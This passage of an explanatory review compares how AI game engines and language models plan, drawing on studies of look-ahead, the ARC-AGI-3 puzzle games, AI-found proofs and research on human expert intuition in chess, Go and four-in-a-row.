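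This test could miss some of the influence of look-ahead. A model may analyse a long sequence of moves and then write that the first move looks strong. If that verdict counts as a paragraph about the first move, it stays in the text when the long sequence is removed, so the text still contains the result of the look-ahead. The scoring function also captures some of what look-ahead would find, because an opponent with an open line of three can win on the next move. Models that gave more weight to such threats won more games.

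Even so, the two tests support the same conclusion. Leela's policy network uses information about its third move without writing anything down, whereas these models wrote out later moves that had little effect on their choice. Chen and colleagues suggest that attention may be poor at passing values back up a tree spread over a long text. Or the models may make so many mistakes about later positions that ignoring those positions is sensible. The study covers one game and models mostly from 2025, so it does not show that current models plan in the same way.

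### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games that OpenAI used with GPT-5.6 Sol, to make memorised knowledge as useless as possible. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal and must work them out by trying actions and watching what changes. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

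The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar objects, and tried not to copy existing video games. To check that two of their games were different enough, they tested whether a single program could solve both while being much shorter than two separate programs combined. They also ran up to a million random actions to make sure nobody could pass the levels after the first by luck.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people who are new to the game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation tested them. Each person saw a game once, had a single attempt, and received the same information as the AI systems. People can solve all the games, while in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. Scores then rose quickly:

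| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra and a gap of about 30 points between the two setups. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

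In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses it when it gets too long. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits this second setup for the higher score. But the second setup contains no knowledge of the games. It gives the same network access to more of its earlier work, so the difference in scores is further evidence of how much these models depend on written intermediate results.

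ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra described unfamiliar games as short sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the position and plan its actions. This resembles following a general procedure more than matching the game to one it remembered. But the four-in-a-row study found that a written plan does not always determine the action, so the rules alone don't show how the model chose its moves.

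It is also unclear how new the games still were by November. Anyone can play some of them online, and developers could have generated many similar games and trained models on them, as the foundation believes happened with its earlier tests. Some of the rise since March may come from training data that covers this kind of game better. But practice on similar games would not teach a model the rules of a secret one, so it still had to discover those during play.

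### Easy questions asked more than once

A high score on hard problems does not guarantee reliable answers to easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 new questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to 85.8 per cent, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4. Small error rates add up under this rule, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time.

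The same five models solved every group at least once within four tries, so they could find the answers but did not always do so. A fixed procedure that works for one variant should work for the others, so this inconsistency looks more like the behaviour of overlapping heuristics. But much of it may simply come from misreading images, which leads to a wrong answer however well the model reasons. Questions about images produced 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text questions.

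Kelly and colleagues built each group of questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy questions in general. The scores show where the models' weaknesses lie, but they probably overstate how often people run into them.

### Proofs that nobody had written

If a mathematical problem really is open, the training data contains no finished answer to it. However, a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had in fact retrieved published solutions that the website listing the problems had missed, which was still useful.

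OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The conjecture concerns a network of points that each need a colour. Every link between two points has a rule that fixes the colour at one end once the other end has its colour. If all the rules are compatible, a program can easily find a solution by choosing a colour for one point and following the links. Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 that the problem is much harder when nearly all, but not all, of the rules are compatible. With enough colours, finding a colouring that satisfies even a small share of the rules would then be as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

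According to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), four papers had brought mathematicians about halfway to proving the conjecture. A model could draw on these partial results, but not on a complete proof. In Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, describes the central construction as completely new.

A version of the proof has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, so readers do not have to trust the model's reasoning. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE points out. Because the problem was open and the proof has been checked, the simplest explanation based on memory, that the model reproduced a stored answer, can be ruled out.

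Solving a new problem does not rule out that a model may have retrieved parts of the solution from its training data. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics distant from geometry. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in Philenews' *Η AI νίκησε τον Erdős*, said that the basic ideas were already in print but that combining them took real ingenuity. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a later proof about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics builds on techniques from the 1980s.

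It can also be hard to tell whether a model has drawn on unpublished work. After OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a mathematician working on a related problem suggested that the model may have used his unpublished research. OpenAI denies this, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

The proofs are even weaker evidence of how the model found them. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 problems and that the October release contained 722 manuscripts. Most attempts used a single prompt, and each solution took about three hours of computation on average. In that time a model can try many approaches and drop those that fail. Mathematics, like a chess endgame, has exact rules that the model can use to correct a poor first guess. Its ideas might come from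 heuristics, resemblance to known proofs or a more general method, and a correct proof could look the same in each case.

The models' own accounts do not settle the question either. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI released ten earlier results in August 2026 with a narration of the model's thinking for each solution. These narrations are more text from the same model, not a record of its activations. To find out which steps mattered, researchers would need to alter the reasoning while the model is still working on the proof, as Chen and colleagues did with four-in-a-row, or analyse the network's internal computations, which they have so far done in detail only for much simpler tasks.

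## How far the comparison with human judgement holds

People often compare engines such as AlphaZero to human experts. In this analogy, the policy is intuition, because it suggests good moves immediately, and the tree search is deliberation. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) echoes the title of a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which contrasts fast, automatic thinking (System 1) with slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The paper presents Expert Iteration, a training method in which a network and a tree search improve each other, as in AlphaZero. The network corresponds to System 1 and the search to System 2.

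Go players already talked about their game in similar terms. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) reports that professionals emphasise their creative intuition, and that people have long thought of Go as a game they can play well without knowing how they do it.

### Recognising patterns

Much of the research on expert intuition began with chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) asked three players, from a novice to a master, to copy a visible position and to rebuild another from memory after looking at it for five seconds. The players' glances and pauses indicated which pieces they treated as a group, or chunk. In experiments like this, masters can rebuild most of a position, while novices remember about eight pieces. When researchers put the same pieces on random squares, masters do only slightly better than novices. Their advantage therefore comes mainly from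 knowing the patterns of real games, and much less from better general memory.

Recognising a chunk can also bring a move to mind. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, describe chunks as familiar groups of three or four pieces that players have learned to associate with typical moves. Template theory adds larger patterns with a fixed core and open slots. A template might contain a castled king and its pawns, with a slot for whichever piece defends them. The slots let a player recognise a familiar structure even when some details are new.

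Herbert Simon defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. Kahneman and Klein quote this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and report an estimate that chess masters know 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns.

A network's policy resembles this kind of intuition in that both use past experience to pick out promising moves without working through every possibility. But Leela's policy does more than Simon's definition covers. Jenner and colleagues found that it uses information about moves two turns ahead, so the policy combines recognition with some look-ahead, even though search is a separate part of the engine's code.

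Human deliberation also depends on recognition. Campitelli and colleagues describe a theory in which a player imagines a move, recognises patterns in the resulting position, and uses them to find the next move to imagine. AlphaZero's search works in much the same way, since it runs the network on each new position it reaches.

Experts outside games also combine recognition with imagination. Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how fire commanders made decisions under time pressure. They expected the commanders to compare two options, but most considered only one. A commander recognised the type of fire, thought of a plausible action and imagined carrying it out. If the action seemed likely to work, the commander went ahead. If not, the commander adjusted it or tried the next idea. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. AlphaZero also starts with moves that its training favours,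 but it usually compares several and plays the one its search has visited most, whereas a fire commander stops at the first action that seems good enough.

### When intuition is reliable

Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were often right and Kahneman had studied people's frequent errors of intuition, but they agreed that how far to trust an expert's intuition depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He remained sure that he could tell who would do well even after the results showed that his assessments had almost no value.

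These conditions also help us judge when to trust a network. Chess and Go have fixed rules and clear results, so they are predictable enough for a network to learn from. However, a network may have had little chance to learn about a particular kind of position. For example, few looped groups probably came up in KataGo's self-play, and its confidence in games against the attackers was as misleading as Kahneman's.

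### How people search

*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes a long-running debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The early chess studies found no difference in how far ahead strong and weak players looked. Campitelli and colleagues think this was probably because those studies used a single, fairly simple position. Later studies found that better players look further ahead when the position requires it.

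Chess is too complicated for researchers to model a player's thinking in detail. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses four-in-a-row, which Chen and colleagues later used to test language models. Its model of a human player scores a position with a weighted sum of features, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. The model adds random noise to the scores and, to represent lapses of attention, leaves out some features at random on each move.

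The model then uses best-first search, which always explores the line that currently looks best. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, scored 2.3 and 1.8. The model starts with the first and explores White's replies. If the best reply lowers the score to 0.3, the model switches to the second move, which now scores higher. It also discards moves with low scores. The search is selective like AlphaZero's, but it takes the best score for each side instead of an average.

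In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8 per cent of moves the researchers had not used to fit it. With 26 empty squares on the board, a random guess would be right about 4 per cent of the time. The model also roughly predicted how long people thought and which squares they looked at. When 30 observers tried to tell its moves from people's, they were right only 55.4 per cent of the time.

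Another 30 people then played over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 points of this and fewer lapses of attention for 46. The players' feature weights got slightly worse, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points. The remaining gain of about 15 points is unexplained. Players of a mobile version of the game also planned deeper with experience, but their weights improved as well, perhaps because they started out worse.

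By the model's estimate, people plan four to six moves ahead, though only loosely after the first few. This number depends on the model's rule for stopping its search, and a version that stops once its choice is unlikely to change gives lower estimates. The finding that people plan further ahead with practice is more reliable, because it appeared in every version the researchers tried.

Practice seems to change how people search, whereas AlphaZero's training changes only its network, and its programmers decide how many positions it searches. But recognition and search also seem to support each other in people. Stronger four-in-a-row players were better at remembering the features that matter in the game, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognising these features faster leaves more time to look ahead. Similarly, Haque and colleagues found that search reduced a strong Leela network's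 mistakes by a larger factor than a weak one's.

People can also adjust how far ahead they plan. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, analysed how 65 people solved up to 90 puzzles in which they had to collect all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. In some puzzles, going to the nearest gem each time was enough, while others required planning as many as eight gems ahead. People's first attempts usually matched planning only as many gems ahead as the puzzle required. A chess network without search, by contrast, performs the same number of steps however hard the position is. The Sokoban network could adjust somewhat, since it learned to walk in circles while it improved its plan.

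Human chess players also search much less than AlphaZero. Eluchans and colleagues cite studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and one in which the figure for grandmasters was 13.8. If Kasparov examined two positions a second, as Schaeffer estimated, AlphaZero examined about 30,000 times as many.

### Experience and new games

According to Kahneman and Klein, strong chess players need about ten years of serious play to build up their patterns. At ten games a day, that would be 36,500 games. AlphaZero's chess training took 44 million, about 1,200 times as many. People need fewer games partly because they also learn from books, teachers and other players' games, and already know a great deal before they start. This makes the comparison a little unfair to AlphaZero.

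Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied what people can do with no experience of a game. They created 121 two-player board games, almost all new to the participants. In most, players take turns placing pieces on a grid and try to get a certain number in a row. The games differ in board size, how many pieces a player can place on the first turn, and which lines count. In some, the player who completes a line loses. More than 1,000 people took part in the experiments.

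In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and looked at an empty board. They estimated how likely a draw was, and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. From these answers, the researchers calculated how much the game favoured the first player. For example, someone might expect 20 per cent of games to be draws and the first player to win 75 per cent of the rest. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the first player's average result would be 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4.

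Collins and colleagues compared these judgements with several models. Their own model, the Intuitive Gamer, scores only the position directly after each possible move, based on how much the move helps the player's own line and blocks the opponent's. It then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. To judge whether a game is fair, it plays about six games against itself and averages the results.

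| Model | Share of the variation in people's judgements explained |
|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | 81% |
| Expert Gamer, which looks about five moves ahead and has a better evaluation | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 60% |
| Intuitive Gamer without random choice | 53% |
| Random moves | 47% |

Because people disagreed with one another, no model could be expected to explain more than about 82 per cent of the variation in their average judgements. The Intuitive Gamer explains nearly all of that. People's judgements were also fairly accurate. For 78 of the games, the researchers could work out the result of perfect play, which accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

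Another 302 people played some of the games once each. The Intuitive Gamer typically assigned the moves they chose about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice the probability of random play. It was the best model for 37 of the 41 games. It did worse on noughts and crosses, which people already knew, and on some of the games where completing a line loses. Near the end of a game, models that looked further ahead did about as well.

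These findings do not necessarily conflict with the evidence that four-in-a-row players plan four to six moves ahead. Those players had played the same game many times, while the people in this study were playing each game for the first time. The first-time players may have started with a shallow search that would have deepened with practice.

The results are a problem for a simple analogy between AlphaZero and human judgement. In AlphaZero, the quick judgement comes from the trained network, and simulating moves is the slower part. People may judge a new game quickly by simulating a few rough games, so what feels like intuition may be a very small search.

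The study also shows that AlphaZero lacks a way to get useful heuristics directly from the rules of a new game, as people seem to do. One such heuristic is that making progress towards a line is good. AlphaZero's search could be given the new rules, but its trained network would be of little help because it was trained on a different game. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search can assess a new game without any training, but in the researchers' tests it evaluated almost 10,000 times as many positions as the Intuitive Gamer.

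However, Collins and colleagues wrote those heuristics into their model, so it doesn't explain how people find them. Most people have played noughts and crosses or something similar, so the games were new examples of a familiar type. It is an open question whether people would judge an unfamiliar game like Go this well from its rules.

### Predicting people's moves

A network can also learn to predict which chess moves people will play. Maia-3, the network that Monroe and colleagues trained on human games, receives both players' ratings along with the position. Its largest version, which has 79 million parameters and uses no search, predicted the person's move 57.1 per cent of the time on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. Adding search made almost no difference to an earlier network with 355 million parameters, which scored 55.7 per cent without it and 55.9 per cent with it.

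A network can learn which moves people's thinking tends to lead to without doing the same thinking, so its predictions don't show that the people in these games did not search. Monroe and colleagues also found that Maia-3 predicts moves better when it is given the previous seven positions. A perfect player would rarely need these, but people make plans and stick to them, and the earlier positions reveal some of those plans.

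An old study of psychologists' judgements shows the difference between imitating a person's judgements and sharing the process behind them. In the study, as described by Kahneman and Klein, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test results. Goldberg then fitted a separate weighted sum of the test's 11 scales to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, these sums were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the clinicians' inconsistency, since a person may judge the same case differently on another day and a formula does not. For a similar reason, the chess networks of Zhang and colleagues outplayed the people they imitated when a low temperature removed some of the random mistakes.

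In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) used this difference to improve a theory of how people think. They trained networks on about 10 million games of four-in-a-row from a mobile app. The best network, which had no search program, predicted 41.7 per cent of people's moves. It typically assigned about 1.35 times as much probability to the moves people chose as the planning model of van Opheusden and colleagues did.

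Kuperwajs and colleagues used the network to find what the planning model lacked, not as an explanation of human play. They looked for positions where the network predicted people's moves and the planning model did not, because these showed regular patterns in human play that the model was missing, such as a preference for certain opening moves. They tried three kinds of change to the model, and a version that weighs defence differently closed about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network.

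Maia-3 also relies on deeper layers when its rating setting is higher, which may parallel human expertise. Litman found a shift of almost one layer for knight forks and about half a layer for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. For all four pieces, the shift continued at each of the 18 steps in rating. Litman notes that the shift is in the same direction as the increase in people's planning depth with expertise.

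But a shift to deeper layers does not mean that the network is looking further ahead. The heads that mattered for blunders also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper, even though the network became less likely to choose blunders. If the shift reflected longer plans, it should be greater for longer checkmates. Litman compared the first move of each checkmate with the network's best alternative. The heads that mattered for the checkmating move shifted an extra 0.15 layers for checkmate in one move, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, which are too close to tell apart.

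At higher rating settings, the network appears to rely more on specialised pattern detectors. One early head contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating, but two later heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks as the rating rose. At least one of the later heads seems to detect squares from which a knight could attack two pieces. These results fit the idea of expertise as pattern recognition at least as well as they fit deeper planning.

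### Whether AlphaGo has insight

Halina tests AlphaGo against the standards psychologists use for animals. In one experiment, food hangs from a perch on a long string. A bird can reach it only by pulling up some string, holding it with a foot and pulling again. Some ravens solve this on their first try, apparently without trial and error. Psychologists call this insight. According to Halina, it seems to require the animal to imagine the result of an action before trying it, and to understand general properties, such as how objects connect, that also apply in other situations.

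Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first ability. Its search tries out moves and replies before choosing one, and it explores some moves to which the policy gives a low probability. But AlphaGo lacks the second ability. It learned to play on a 19-by-19 board under one set of rules. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points gets extra points. A human player can take this into account straight away, while AlphaGo's networks would still evaluate positions by the old rules.

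One objection is that AlphaGo's ability to imagine moves is not really its own, because programmers wrote the search and gave it the rules, whereas a raven has to know or learn how string behaves. If this difference matters, the Sokoban network is a better example than AlphaGo, since it learned to form plans without a search program.

Someone could also object that AlphaGo's narrowness is weak evidence that neural networks in general are narrow. GPT-6.2 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, which AlphaGo could not do, so a system based on a neural network need not be limited to one game. This does not refute Halina, whose argument concerns AlphaGo and its successors.

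Human expertise can also be narrow. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are on random squares. Campitelli and colleagues compared 25 strong chess players with 25 psychology students on a planning puzzle about moving balls between pegs. The chess players solved 98 per cent of the problems and the students 72 per cent. This doesn't show that chess improves planning, because good planners may be more likely to become good at chess. Go players can adapt to Tibetan Go because they understand the new rule and can reason about it, even if most of their Go patterns come from the standard game.

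Halina does not conclude that AlphaGo lacks creativity. AlphaGo changed how professionals think about Go by playing moves that broke their conventions. For example, it sometimes plays repeatedly on the second line from the edge, known in a Go proverb as "the route to defeat". Professionals also study joseki, standard sequences they consider fair to both sides, but AlphaGo often leaves these early to play elsewhere. Halina suggests that proverbs and joseki help people learn but can also make other possibilities harder to see.

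### Mistakes

People and networks both make mistakes out of habit. Campitelli and colleagues describe experiments where chess players chose a familiar solution over a better one, although strong players could sometimes resist doing so. The forgotten puzzles in Leela look similar, since the network drops a winning sacrifice for the kind of safe move that is usually right. Mészáros and colleagues' network used standard opening moves in Chess960, and people also rely on openings they have memorised.

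Other human mistakes come from what people leave out of their search. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* reports that people playing *k*-in-a-row games, where the aim is to get *k* pieces in a line, concentrate on winning lines that their own last move makes possible. This saves effort and works well overall, but it makes them miss the opponent's winning moves. AlphaZero's search can also miss a move to which its policy gives a low probability, but it applies the same selection rule on both players' turns.

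A network has no close equivalent to lapses of attention, because it gives the same output whenever it receives the same position. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, people planned further ahead but did not play better, and the model suggests this was because they also overlooked more features. An engine's errors are more systematic. Attackers could repeatedly exploit KataGo's misjudgement of loops, whereas a human player who overlooks a threatened loop can learn from a single explanation to count its liberties.

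### Explaining a decision

Experts often cannot say how they reached a judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but who could not at first explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases in detail and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the signs they had identified to train other nurses.

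Schut and colleagues similarly extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. In both cases, others could use the expert's knowledge only after researchers had found a way to describe it. But the nurses could answer questions about what they had noticed, while AlphaZero produces only probabilities and values.

A human player can also describe a plan or the opponent's reply that ruled out a move. These explanations are useful for teaching, but Kahneman and Klein warn that people cannot be relied on to explain their decisions accurately. Researchers can more easily check which information a network's choice depends on, by using activation patching.
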